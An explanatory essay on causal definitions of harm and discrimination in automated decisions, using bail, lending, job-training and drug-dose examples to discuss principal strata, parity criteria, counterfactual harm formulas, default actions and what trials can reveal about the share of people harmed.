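# Causal definitions of harm and discrimination in automated decisions

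## Potential outcomes, principal strata and parity measures

A causal definition of harm compares a person's outcome under a decision with the outcome the same person would have had under a different one. A causal definition of discrimination either compares people whom the decision would affect in the same way or depends on whether a different race or sex would have led to a different decision. In the more familiar approach, an auditor calculates the share of each group that a bank refuses or a court detains and checks whether the shares match. This requires only records of what happened, while the causal definitions also require a way to learn what would have happened otherwise. Most of the difficulty in using them comes from that requirement.

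Automated decision systems predict something about a person, and an organisation then acts on the prediction. Raji, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Predictions and Interventions*, give lending, hospital care, advice for students at risk of dropping out and pretrial detention as examples, and point out that a prediction can change someone's outcome only by changing a decision. In criminal courts, a judge still makes that decision and may ignore the risk score. The evidence reviewed in *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) suggests that such scores have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. The causal definitions apply to the decision itself, whether a judge or an algorithm makes it.

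### The bail example

Suppose a judge or an algorithm must decide whether to detain or release someone the police have just arrested. D = 1 means detention until the case is over, and D = 0 means release. Y = 1 means the arrestee commits a new crime before the case is over, and Y = 0 means they do not. Y = 1 is bad for the victim and the public, and usually for the arrestee, who may face another charge.

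Each arrestee has two potential outcomes, Y(1) under detention and Y(0) under release. The recorded outcome Y is the one for the decision actually made. For one person, the effect of detention is Y(1) − Y(0), which is −1 if detention prevents a crime, +1 if it causes one and 0 if it makes no difference. The average effect is the mean of these differences over a population, E[Y(1) − Y(0)]. One can also average over a narrower group, such as arrestees under 25 with no previous convictions.

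Two potential outcomes with two possible values each make four kinds of arrestee. Statisticians call each kind a principal stratum, meaning a group of people who share the same full set of potential outcomes. Imai and Jiang (2020), in *Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making*, gave the four strata of the bail example these names:

| Stratum | New crime under release, Y(0) | New crime under detention, Y(1) | What detention does |
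|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | No (0) | No (0) | Nothing |
| Preventable | Yes (1) | No (0) | Prevents a crime |
| Dangerous | Yes (1) | Yes (1) | Nothing |
| Backlash | No (0) | Yes (1) | Brings about a crime |

A "dangerous" arrestee is one who would commit a new crime whatever the judge decides, so detention does not change Y. The person need not be violent. Detention prevents a new crime only for preventable arrestees. Imai and Jiang treat the stratum as a characteristic that a person has before the hearing. The judge's decision cannot change the stratum, but it determines which of the person's two potential outcomes is observed.

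*Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities* (Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang, 2023) uses the same four strata for medical treatment but codes the outcome the opposite way, so that Y = 1 means the patient survives. The pair Y(0) = 1, Y(1) = 0, which in the bail example describes a crime that detention prevents, here describes a patient who dies because of the treatment. Interpreting a stratum therefore requires knowing which outcome value is bad, and for whom.

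### Why nobody's stratum is visible

A released arrestee who commits a new crime is either preventable or dangerous. The record cannot show which, because it does not contain what the person would have done if detained. A released arrestee who commits no new crime is safe or backlash. A detained arrestee with no new crime is safe or preventable, and a detained arrestee with one is dangerous or backlash. Every combination of decision and outcome therefore mixes two strata, and adding more people to the record does not separate them. Raji and colleagues call this obstacle by its usual name, the "fundamental problem of causal inference".

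The obstacle matters partly because we cannot learn what we want to know about individuals from the average effect. Two imaginary counties with four arrestees each illustrate this.

| Arrestee | East County | Y(0) | Y(1) | West County | Y(0) | Y(1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dangerous | 1 | 1 | Preventable | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Preventable | 1 | 0 | Preventable | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | Safe | 0 | 0 | Backlash | 0 | 1 |
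| 4 | Safe | 0 | 0 | Safe | 0 | 0 |
| New crimes | | 2 | 1 | | 2 | 1 |

Each county has two new crimes if the judge releases everyone and one if the judge detains everyone, so the average effect of detention is −1/4 in both. Detention prevents one crime and causes none in East County, but in West County it prevents two and causes one, so detaining everyone there makes one arrestee in four worse off than release would.

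An experiment would not distinguish the two counties. If a coin toss decided which of thousands of arrestees, in the same proportions, went to jail, about half of the released and a quarter of the detained would commit a new crime in both counties. Wu and Wang (2026), in *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy*, construct a similar medical case, with Y = 1 for survival. In each of two subgroups, 40% of patients would survive without treatment and 60% with it, an average gain of 20 percentage points. In one subgroup the treatment saves 20% and kills nobody, while in the other it saves 50% and kills 30%. A randomised trial reveals the distribution of outcomes with and without treatment but, as *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) notes, not which treated outcome and which untreated outcome belong to the same person.

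### Identification and the assumptions that buy it

Data and stated assumptions identify a quantity if together they fix its value. If they fix only a range, the quantity is partially identified, and the ends of the range are its bounds. The coin-toss experiment identifies the average effect but not the size of the backlash stratum, because there are four unknown shares, one for each stratum, and only three equations relating them: the four shares add up to one, the preventable and dangerous shares add up to the crime rate under release, and the dangerous and backlash shares add up to the crime rate under detention.

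Courts do not make decisions at random, so estimating even the average effect requires an assumption. The usual one is unconfoundedness, which means that the decision is independent of the potential outcomes given the recorded covariates. In other words, among arrestees with the same recorded covariates, the judge's decision is unrelated to how they would behave under either decision.

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, of the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score based on criminal history and age. Whether the judge saw the score was random, but the judge still chose the bail. Of the 1,410 arrestees whom the judge released on a signed promise to return, 413 (29%) committed a new crime. Of the 481 who had to post cash bail, 110 (23%) did. The six-point gap is not the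 effect of cash bail, because the judge tended to be harsher with people who had higher scores. Adjusting for the score and other recorded facts would help, but the judge also read a police affidavit about the incident and sometimes heard about the arrestee's job and family. If those details are related to both the bail decision and later behaviour but are missing from the data, unconfoundedness fails.

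Unconfoundedness does not determine how the two potential outcomes are paired within each person. For that, researchers often add monotonicity, the assumption that a decision never moves anyone's outcome in one specified direction. In the bail example, this means that detention never causes a crime, or Y(1) ≤ Y(0) for everyone. The backlash stratum is then empty, leaving three unknown shares and three equations. The dangerous share is the crime rate under detention, the preventable share is the drop in the crime rate due to detention, and the remainder is safe.

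For both counties, this calculation gives 25% dangerous, 25% preventable and 50% safe. That is correct for East County but wrong for West County, and the mistake cannot be detected from West County's data. If crime is higher under detention than under release, the preventable share is negative, and Imai and colleagues note that at least one of the assumptions must then be false. This is only a partial check, because West County passes it even though its result is wrong.

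The plausibility of monotonicity depends on what D and Y record. *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (2025) uses New York City bail data (with D = 1 for release, the reverse of the coding here) in which a detained person cannot, by construction, commit pretrial misconduct, so the dangerous and backlash strata are empty and monotonicity holds by definition. It does not hold by definition in Dane County, where the judge chooses between a signed promise and cash bail, and some people pay the bail and go free, as Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues explain in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024). Imai and colleagues also found some new crimes among arrestees who were in custody, and they concede that the strain of raising bail money could push someone into crime.

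The length of the follow-up matters at least as much. Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2018), in *The Effects of Pretrial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment*, used the more or less random assignment of arrestees to stricter or more lenient bail judges. According to a passage quoted in *Evaluating the Costs and Benefits of Pretrial Detention and Release*, a study of Bernalillo County, New Mexico, they found that release raises the chance of rearrest before the case ends by 13.4 percentage points and lowers it afterwards by 15.0 points. Over the whole period they found no net effect of detention on crime. Because this null result combines two large, opposite effects, it is not evidence that detention changes nobody's behaviour. Monotonicity is plausible for crimes committed before trial but cannot hold for rearrests after it, because detention could not raise that rate on average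 unless it caused at least some people to be rearrested.

### Three criteria that use only observed data

The counting approach avoids these assumptions by comparing recorded decisions and recorded outcomes across groups. Let A be a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race or sex on which discrimination is judged. Imai and Jiang set out three common criteria:

- **Statistical parity**, which they call overall parity: Pr(D | A) = Pr(D). The court detains the same proportion of every group.
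- **Calibration**: Pr(Y | D, A) = Pr(Y | D). Among detained arrestees the rate of new crime is the same in every group, and likewise among released ones.
- **Accuracy**: Pr(D | Y, A) = Pr(D | Y). Among arrestees who committed a new crime, the court had detained the same proportion of every group, and likewise among those who committed none.

The last two words have other meanings in the study of risk scores. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, for instance, use "accuracy" for the overall proportion of correct predictions and "calibration" for the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. A score can be calibrated in that sense even if decisions based on it fail the criterion above.

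Calibration and accuracy both treat Y as a fact about the arrestee. In the bail example it is partly a result of what the judge did. Suppose that detention prevents all new crime, and that groups A and B each contain 100 arrestees, 40 of them preventable and 60 safe. In group A the judge detains 30 of the preventable arrestees and 10 of the safe ones. In group B the judge does it the wrong way round and detains 10 preventable and 30 safe. The court's records then look like this:

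| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Detained, no new crime | 40 | 40 |
| Released, new crime | 10 | 30 |
| Released, no new crime | 50 | 30 |

Statistical parity holds because the judge detains 40% of each group. Calibration fails because 17% of the people released from group A commit a new crime, compared with 50% in group B. Accuracy requires equal detention rates across the groups, both among people who commit a new crime and among people who do not. The first condition holds under any policy if detention prevents every crime, because only released people can then commit one and the detention rate among those who do is zero in both groups. The second condition fails, with rates of 44% in group A and 57% in group B, but the people who commit no new crime include both those who would not have offended if released and those whom detention kept from offending.

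The two groups are identical, and the judge's errors produced the whole difference between their recorded crime rates of 10% and 30%. An auditor who relied on those rates would think group B three times as prone to crime. Principal fairness would expose the errors because it compares preventable arrestees in one group with preventable arrestees in the other, and does the same for safe arrestees.

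Past decisions also affect the data in other ways. Raji and colleagues describe selective labels, which are outcomes recorded only for people who received a particular decision. If a court detains someone, for example, nobody learns whether that person would have failed to appear after release. They also warn of "zombie predictions", which overstate current risk because the model was trained on records that predate a helpful intervention.

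### Two questions, and one outcome that cannot answer both

A decision leaves someone worse off if D has a harmful effect on Y, which can happen even in a population with only one group. Unjustified differences in how a decision-maker treats groups concern the relation between A and D. Either can occur without the other. A judge who detains every arrestee treats all races alike, yet makes every backlash arrestee worse off. If the judge instead detains the safe arrestees of one race and releases those of another, the judge treats the races unequally but causes no new crime, because safe arrestees commit none whether detained or released.

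That last description leaves out the freedom that safe people lose in jail. Y does not capture this loss because it measures new crime, which is a harm to the public. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues describe the judge's task as balancing public safety and the running of the courts against the costs of incarceration, which fall first on the arrestee. Dobbie and colleagues found that detention makes conviction more likely, mainly because more defendants plead guilty, which they think reflects the weaker bargaining position of people in detention. They also found that detention lowers formal employment and the receipt of work- and tax-related benefits.

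An analyst could instead use job loss as the outcome, setting Y = 1 for an arrestee who loses a job. Some arrestees would then belong to different strata. Detention appears not to affect someone who is safe with respect to crime, but that person may be in the backlash stratum with respect to job loss. Imai and Jiang make a similar point about discrimination, that a way of making decisions may be fair with respect to one outcome but unfair with respect to another.

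## What it means for a decision to harm someone

To define harm, an analyst must choose both an outcome, such as a new crime or a lost job, and something to compare it with. Philosophers most often compare it with what would have happened without the decision. On the counterfactual comparative account, an event harms a person who would have been better off without it and benefits a person who would have been worse off. Purshouse (2016), in *A Defence of the Counterfactual Account of Harm*, calls this the dominant theory and names the philosopher Joel Feinberg as its most famous proponent. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, defines the comparison more strictly, using the closest possible world in which the event does not occur, roughly the one that otherwise differs least from ours.

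Suppose a bank's automated system refuses Amina a loan for a car, which she wants so that she can take a better job across town. If she would otherwise have got the loan, bought the car and taken the job, the refusal harmed her. The size of the harm is the difference between how well off she is and how well off she would have been.

A simpler definition, which compares Amina's situation before and after the refusal, misses this because she had no car on either day. Another defines harm as causing a state that is bad in itself, such as pain or disability, but people who are doing well can also be harmed. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) gives the example of a thief who harms a lottery winner by taking half the winnings, although having half a jackpot is not bad in itself. The counterfactual account also explains how a painless death can harm someone, since the person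 loses the life they would have had. Even Carlson, a critic, grants in *More Problems for the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm and Benefit* that the account has several virtues and is "probably the most widely held".

*A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (Klocksiem, 2012) addresses five objections, including that the account makes it hard to see how one could harm a person while benefiting them, and that it implies many harms where there is only one. The objections that matter most for automated decisions concern refusals that made no difference and benefits that nobody owed.

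### Refusals that would have happened anyway

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) retells a story from the philosopher Ben Bradley. Batman drops dead of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. Without the heart attack, the cannonball would have killed him, so on the counterfactual comparative account the heart attack did not harm him. Philosophers call this preemption, because the heart attack killed him before the cannonball could.

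Lending systems can produce the same pattern. Suppose two lenders jointly fund car loans, and the second lender's system receives an application only if the first lender's system approves it. The first system refuses Amina, and the second would have refused her if the first had approved her. She would have had no loan either way, so the account implies that the first refusal did her no harm, even if an error in her file caused it. The second lender did not harm her either, because it never made a decision about her.

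Overdetermination is the version in which both events happen. If the two systems score Amina at the same moment and both refuse her a loan, removing either refusal leaves the other in place, so neither counts as harming her. Yet she would have the loan if both had approved. Lenders that buy their scores from the same vendor could easily end up in this position, and each could truthfully say that its own refusal made no difference.

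Richens and colleagues compare two cases in which Alice does something bad to Bob but prevents something worse. In the first, she steals $1 from him just before a better thief can steal $2. In the second, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, too far away to stop her, shoots him so that he dies painlessly. In both cases Bob is better off than he would have been otherwise, so by the plain counterfactual test Alice doesn't harm him. Yet most people would say that Alice harmed Bob by stealing from him, and fewer would say that she harmed him by shooting him. Since the two cases have the same causal structure, Richens and colleagues conclude that judging them well requires two different measures of harm.

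One reply to these cases, developed by Neil Feit and others, attributes the harm to several events together. A group of events harms someone if it is the smallest group such that the person would have been better off had none of them occurred. On this view, the two simultaneous refusals harm Amina together, although neither harms her alone. *Plural harm*, a critique of this approach, lists Hanna among several philosophers who suggest that any successful modification of the counterfactual account needs this kind of joint harm. It also cites Petersson's objection that the approach conflicts with one of the account's main motivations, the idea that harming someone requires making a difference for the worse. Preemption is an even harder case because the second lender's refusal never took place and so cannot belong to the group. A defender has to include some other event instead, such as the second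 lender's adoption of the rule that would have excluded her. The approach also gives no verdict on either lender individually, which an auditor of one company would need.

One could also distinguish overall harm, which the counterfactual account defines, from pro tanto harm, which is harm in some respect. This distinction works well for the $1 theft, in which Bob loses a dollar but ends up with more money than he would otherwise have had. It helps less with the joint lenders, because the second refusal would have deprived Amina of exactly what the first did, so it is hard to name any respect in which the first left her worse off.

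In *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit*, Thieme argues that the objections from preemption, overdetermination and choice all arise because the account they target mistakenly judges every act by the same criterion. On Thieme's view, a situation raises questions about what is good for the person, and a judgement of harm should give priority to the acts directly relevant to a given question. In Amina's case, the question might be whether she gets credit, and the relevant acts would be approval and refusal. This approach seems promising for lending, but somebody still has to decide which question a situation raises, and a bank and its customers may well disagree.

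### Failing to benefit

The account also seems to count some harmless decisions as harmful. In one example, Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the account implies that Batman harmed him. By the same reasoning, a bank that uses a marketing model to send a cheap loan offer to 10,000 customers harms every other customer who would have gained from one.

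Feit accepts that failing to benefit someone can be a way of harming them. This makes harming common, and Feit defends the account by arguing that the mere fact that an act harms someone matters less morally than philosophers usually think. *Feit on the normative importance of harm* (2023) argues that this defence fails. Accepting Feit's defence would be inconvenient for regulation, because laws and safety policies that refer to harm are based on the assumption that companies have a strong reason to avoid harming people.

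These objections concern particular kinds of case, but Wingårdh's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026) argues that counterfactual accounts also get most standard cases of harm wrong. On this view, in most standard cases it is not true that the victim would have been better off without the harm, but it is also not true that the victim would not have been better off. Pitcovski and Peet (2022) raised a related puzzle earlier in *Counterfactuals, indeterminacy, and value*. The tables of arrestees in the previous section give each person a definite outcome under the decision the judge did not make. If Wingårdh is right, many of those entries have no correct value. The best-known formal definition of harm uses probabilities instead, but it does not avoid the problem, because it derives them from a model in which each person's outcome under every decision is already fixed.

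### A formula for harm

That definition comes from Richens and colleagues. They begin with a structural causal model, a set of equations that calculate each variable from its causes and a noise term. The noise term stands for everything relevant about a person that the other variables leave out. Given its value, the equations determine what would happen to that person under any decision.

An analyst must add a utility function, U, which scores outcomes from the point of view of the person affected, and a default action, which is the alternative to compare the decision with. Write d for the decision, d₀ for the default action, x for the person's recorded characteristics and y for the outcome. The calculation then has four steps:

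1. Score what actually happened, U(d, x, y).
2. Use the model to find how likely each outcome y* would have been for the same person under the default action, given what did happen.
3. For each y*, take the amount by which the default would have been better, or zero if it would have been no better.
4. Average these amounts, using the probabilities from step 2.

In symbols, the harm is

h(d, x, y) = Σ P(Y(d₀) = y* | d, x, y) × max{0, U(d₀, x, y*) − U(d, x, y)},

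where the sum runs over all possible values of y*. The benefit, b, has the same form with the two utilities swapped. To assess a decision in advance, one averages h and b over the outcomes that the decision might produce.

Richens and colleagues illustrate the formula with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Y = 1 means the patient survives, and utility is 1 for survival and 0 for death. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% but kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction. Whether a patient has this reaction is unrelated to whether they would have survived untreated. The default action is no treatment.

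| | Survive | Die, but would have lived untreated (expected harm) | Live, but would have died untreated (expected benefit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 0% | 30% |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 10% | 40% |

A patient who dies after treatment 1 would have died anyway, so h = 0. A patient who dies after treatment 2 would have had an even chance of living without treatment, so h = 0.5. Since 20% of patients given treatment 2 die, its expected harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. With utilities of 0 and 1, expected harm equals the fraction negatively affected, which is the share of patients whom the treatment leaves worse off.

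Both treatments raise survival by 30 percentage points, which equals the benefit minus the harm in each row. Richens and colleagues prove that the gain in expected utility over the default always equals expected benefit minus expected harm. An agent that maximises expected utility is therefore indifferent between the two treatments, and will accept any amount of extra harm in exchange for an equal extra benefit.

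A harm-averse agent maximises the expected value of U − λh, where U is utility, h is harm and λ sets the size of the penalty for harm. At λ = 0 the agent ignores harm. For larger values it accepts one more unit of expected harm only in return for at least 1 + λ units of expected benefit. With any positive λ, the agent prefers treatment 1 to treatment 2. If treatment 1 were unavailable, the agent would still give treatment 2 unless λ exceeded 3, because the expected benefit of treatment 2 (40%) is four times its expected harm (10%).

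Aversion to harm is different from aversion to risk. In another of their examples, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a clever trade that adds $10 to the return whatever happens, or cancel the investment and return the $80. An assistant that maximises expected return multiplies the investment by 20, which would turn a $100 loss into a $2,000 loss. A risk-averse assistant, which subtracts a multiple of the variance from the expected return, never makes the clever trade, however risk-averse it is. It changes the size of the investment or cancels it, because its objective treats ordinary market swings as if the assistant had caused them. A harm-averse assistant, using Alice's untouched investment as the default, makes the clever trade if its degree of harm aversion, λ, is about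 12 or more. Below that, it also multiplies the investment by 20.

### Why factual objectives can fail

The main theorem of Richens and colleagues implies that no factual objective avoids needless harm in every environment. A factual objective depends only on the person's characteristics, the action and the outcome that occurred, so it uses no counterfactuals. One example is a score that rates a death after treatment 2 as worse than a death after treatment 1. Rewards based on human feedback can also be factual objectives.

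The theorem depends on two definitions. An action is strictly harmful if some other action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. Utility is outcome-dependent if, for any two of the actions under consideration, the best result of one is better than the worst result of the other. This rules out cases such as a patient who would rather die treated than live untreated. If utility is outcome-dependent for the default and two other actions, then for every factual objective there is some change in how actions produce outcomes after which maximising the objective can lead to a strictly harmful action. Retraining the agent in the new environment does not prevent this. Maximising the harm-averse objective never leads to a strictly harmful action when λ is above zero.

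The proof uses the same gap in the data that made East County and West County indistinguishable. If two actions have equal expected utility and neither is the default, one can construct two worlds that have identical outcome rates under every action but pair those outcomes differently within individuals, so that the first action is more harmful in one world and the second is more harmful in the other. A factual objective gives each action the same score in both worlds, so if it ranks either action higher, it favors the more harmful action in one of them. If it ranks the actions equally, it gives the agent no reason to avoid the more harmful one.

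This result shows that such a change exists, but not how often a deployed system would meet one or how much harm would follow. The proposed remedy, a harm-averse objective, works because it takes the causal model as given. An agent that has only outcome data from the two worlds cannot calculate expected harm in them either. Richens and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest using an upper bound on harm when the model is unknown. In the treatment example, harm cannot exceed the share of patients who would survive untreated (50%) or the share who die when treated (20%). The bound is therefore 20% for both treatments, so an agent using it could not tell them apart.

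### The drug-dose experiment

Richens and colleagues tested the harm-averse objective on choosing a dose of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. They used a statistical model that other researchers had fitted in a meta-analysis of randomised trials, and treated no patients themselves. The model predicts how much a patient's symptoms improve at each daily dose. Here Y is the improvement on a standard symptom scale, so a higher Y is better for the patient. Utility equals Y, and the default action is a dose of zero.

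The dose with the greatest expected improvement was 19.3 mg a day, but with λ = 100 the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. A lower dose that gave up 0.2% of the greatest expected improvement halved the expected harm, and one that gave up 2% reduced the harm by 90%.

These percentages are large partly because the initial harm was so small. With the parameters that Richens and colleagues publish, the expected harm at 19.3 mg is about 0.005 points on the symptom scale, compared with an expected improvement of about 10.4 points. Roughly one patient in 240 would do worse on this dose than on no drug. This is why it takes a penalty as heavy as λ = 100 to move the dose by 2 mg.

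The harm figures also depend on an assumption that the trials do not test. In the model, part of the variation between patients is unrelated to dose, and each patient has the same amount of it at their actual dose as at a dose of zero, so it cancels when the model compares the two. If the amount differed between the two doses, more patients could be worse off on the drug than the model implies, even with the same average improvement at every dose.

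A second test concerned risk aversion. In the original model, variance rises with the dose, so an objective that penalises variance also chooses lower doses and appears safe. Richens and colleagues then altered the model so that untreated patients varied a lot and higher doses reduced the variation. In the altered model, the risk-averse objective chose a dose with less expected improvement and more expected harm than the dose that maximised improvement. The example shows how the theorem could apply to a reasonable objective, although they constructed the change for this purpose and did not observe it in patients.

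### A definition based on actual causes

Beckers and colleagues published a rival definition in the same year. It replaces the default action with a default utility, a level of well-being the person could reasonably expect. It also uses actual causation, a more permissive test than asking whether the result would have been different without the action. An action counts as an actual cause if changing it would have changed the result while some other facts stayed as they actually were.

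Under one causal definition, an action harms a person if the outcome's utility is below the default and the action, compared with some alternative, caused this outcome instead of a better one. The harm is strict if, in addition, the alternative would not have led to an even worse outcome with nothing else artificially held fixed.

In the earlier example, the first lender refused Amina, and the second would have refused her if the first had approved. Suppose her utility is 1 if she has the loan and 0 if she does not. With approval as the default action, the formula of Richens and colleagues gives a harm of zero, because she would have had no loan even if the first lender had approved. They also offer a path-specific version, which ignores effects that pass through chosen intermediate steps. If one ignores the first decision's effect on the second lender, the harm is 1, because approval would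 have given her the loan.

The test for actual causation gives the second answer without a separate choice of path. The second lender did not refuse Amina. If we hold that fact fixed and change the first decision to approval, she gets the loan, so the refusal caused her to go without it. Whether the refusal also harmed her depends on the default utility.

| Definition | What the analyst chooses | Did the first refusal harm Amina? |
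|---|---|---|
| Richens and colleagues | Default action: approval | No |
| Richens and colleagues, path-specific | Default action: approval, with the second lender's behaviour held fixed | Yes |
| Beckers and colleagues | Default utility: having the loan | Yes, strictly |
| Beckers and colleagues | Default utility: having no loan | No |

Beckers and colleagues illustrate strict harm with the example of a self-driving car that detects a stationary vehicle eight seconds before it would crash into it. Because the car's rules allow the driver, Bob, ten seconds to take over, it steers into the safety fence without alerting him. Bob is injured, though less badly than he would have been in the crash. Compared with doing nothing, hitting the fence harms Bob but does not strictly harm him. Bob replies that the car could have alerted him and that he would have avoided both the vehicle and the fence.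 If one adds that option to the model and accepts his claim, the car strictly harmed him. Bob's dispute with the manufacturer is about which alternatives the car had, not about what happened.

Richens and colleagues object that too many decisions count as harmful under the definition. In their main counterexample, a soldier is drowning while his officer stands on the bank and two enemy sharpshooters watch. One will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and the other will shoot if he does not. The officer does nothing, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. The soldier would have died whatever the officer did. But if we hold fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter did not fire, a rescue would have succeeded. The officer's inaction is therefore a harm under the definition, whereas Richens and colleagues think he merely failed to benefit the soldier.

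The counterexample is persuasive, but it is structured much like the joint lenders case. In both, the alternative would have triggered a second obstacle, which the test keeps inactive. Many people will want to say that the lender harmed Amina but the officer did not harm the soldier. If they are right, the difference must come from something outside the causal model, perhaps that the lender chose to refuse her while the officer could not have saved anyone.

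Richens and colleagues also object to the range of comparisons in a numerical version of Beckers and colleagues' definition, which measures harm against the alternative that would have been best for the person. By this measure, treatment 1 causes harm even though it never leaves anyone worse off than no treatment, because some patients who die after it would have lived on treatment 2. Richens and colleagues think this conflicts with how medicine normally describes a drug's harms. They add that checking every alternative and every set of facts to hold fixed becomes impractical in large models, and impossible in their dose example, where the dose can take any value. Beckers and colleagues concede that the calculation is hard in general, but expect models of real disputes about harm to have few variables.

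Beckers and colleagues, in turn, criticise the formula of Richens and colleagues with the example of a doctor who prescribes the standard medicine to a patient, who then has a rare and severe allergic reaction. If the standard medicine is the default action, the formula gives zero harm because the doctor took the default action. Richens and colleagues answer that the default is only a point of comparison, not a judgement about what the doctor ought to have done, and that the natural comparison here is with no treatment. Beckers and colleagues also object that a modeller can tailor the result by choosing the causal paths. That seems fair, although choosing a default utility has much the same effect.

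### Choosing the default action

In the golf clubs example, whether keeping the clubs counts as harm depends on the default. Richens and colleagues take "no gift" as the default, so keeping the clubs harms nobody. If Bob had paid for clubs in a shop, the default would be to hand them over, and a clerk who kept them would harm him. Beckers and colleagues reach similar verdicts with a default utility. On their account, leaving no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one. Both groups regard this flexibility as an advantage, and neither offers a general rule for choosing a default.

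For an automated refusal, the choice can decide the verdict. Return to a single lender whose system refuses Amina, and score a loan that she repays as 1, no loan as 0, and a loan on which she defaults as −2, all from her point of view. Suppose she would repay with a probability of 90%. A human reviewer would have approved her with a probability of 30%, and cannot tell which applicants will repay. Without the system, the bank would have offered no small loans at all, because reviewing each one by hand costs too much. The formula of Richens and colleagues gives these results:

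| Default action | Expected harm of the refusal | Expected benefit of the refusal | Benefit minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 0.90 | 0.20 | −0.70 |
| Human review | 0.27 | 0.06 | −0.21 |
| No system, so no small loans | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The refusal has some benefit in the first two rows because it might have spared Amina a loan she could not repay. Amina and the system are the same in every row. Her lawyer would presumably choose approval as the default, and the bank would choose a world without the system.

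Beckers and colleagues describe a dispute of this kind in medicine, in which both sides can be right about the facts. A hospital's image-reading system is more accurate overall than human readers, but it misses an operable tumour and the patient dies. The family compares the system's reading with what a human would probably have found. The hospital replies that using the system is the best policy, and that the only fair comparison is with other possible outcomes under that policy.

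The philosopher Alastair Norcross holds that no act is harmful in itself, only worse or better for a person than some named alternative. Eggleston, in *Some Acts Really Harm*, rejects this and defends the standard account, in which an act can harm a person without any mention of an alternative. Daniel Immerman proposes a fixed baseline, in which harming people means leaving them worse off than if one had done nothing to them. Johansson and Risberg, in *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm*, argue that this fails when an agent does several things at once. If a bank refuses an application and simultaneously reports it to a credit bureau, it is unclear whether "doing nothing" removes the refusal, the report or both.

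Technical papers also differ on what a decision should be compared with to determine whether it harms someone. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) measures harm against a baseline decision. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has no fixed baseline. It compares any two actions and counts people as harmed if they do worse under the action that is better on average. But pairwise comparisons can form a cycle. In *Counterfactual Harm* (2025), Sawant and Stensrud describe three tuberculosis treatments where B is less harmful than A and C is less harmful than B, yet C is more harmful than A. They prefer interventionist harm, which compares only expected utilities.

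The formula of Richens and colleagues always assigns zero harm to the default action, because an action cannot leave anyone worse off than itself. If a bank names its existing refusal rule as the default, applying that rule therefore counts as harming no one, regardless of the data. The choice of default also determines which court decisions count as harmful. Detaining a backlash arrestee counts as harm if release is the default, because detention brings about a crime that would not otherwise have happened. If detention is the default, that decision counts as harmless, and releasing a preventable arrestee counts as harm instead.

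## How many people a decision makes worse off, and what data can show

Once an analyst has chosen an outcome and a default action, the next step is to find the fraction negatively affected, which is the share of people who do worse under the decision than they would have under the default.

Suppose a job centre wants to replace its old rule for assigning unemployed people to training courses with an algorithm. D = 1 is the new rule and D = 0 is the old one, the default. Y = 1 is the good outcome for a person, having a job six months later, and Y = 0 is not having one. The new rule harms anyone with Y(0) = 1 and Y(1) = 0, who would have a job six months later under the old rule but not under the new one.

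In a large randomised trial, 60% of people get a job under the new rule and 50% under the old. As in the bail example, the trial does not show how many people would get a job under both rules, and the harmed share depends entirely on that number.

### What a trial can establish

Let the harmed share, h, be the people who would find work under the old rule but not under the new one. The rest of the 50% who would find work under the old rule, or 50% − h, would find work under both. Since 60% would find work under the new rule, 10% + h would find work only under that rule, and they benefit from the change. That leaves 40% − h who would find work under neither. None of these shares can be negative, so h lies between 0 and 40%.

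| | Least possible harm | Most possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Job under both rules | 50% | 10% |
| Job under the old rule only (harmed) | 0% | 40% |
| Job under the new rule only (benefits) | 10% | 50% |
| Job under neither | 40% | 0% |

Both columns, and every value of h between them, match the trial's results exactly, so a larger trial would not narrow this range.

In general, if p₁ is the success rate under the new rule and p₀ the rate under the old one, then

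max{0, p₀ − p₁} ≤ harmed share ≤ min{p₀, 1 − p₁}.

The share of people harmed is at least the fall in the success rate, or zero if the rate doesn't fall. A harmed person must succeed under the old rule and fail under the new one, so the share is at most the old rule's success rate or the new rule's failure rate, whichever is smaller. The range is narrow only when one of the two success rates is close to 0 or 100%.

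### Dividing the population

Now suppose that half of the participants are under 40 and that the trial's results differ sharply by age.

| | Job under new rule | Job under old rule | Harmed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 100% | 30% | 0% |
| 40 and over | 20% | 70% | 50% to 70% |
| Everyone | 60% | 50% | 25% to 35% |

The new rule cannot harm anyone under 40, because they all find work under it. Among older people the success rate falls by 50 points, so the rule must harm at least half of them. Averaging over the two halves puts the share of people harmed between 25% and 35%, although the overall success rates are the same as before. This harm did not show up in the calculation for the whole population because younger people's gains cancelled older people's losses.

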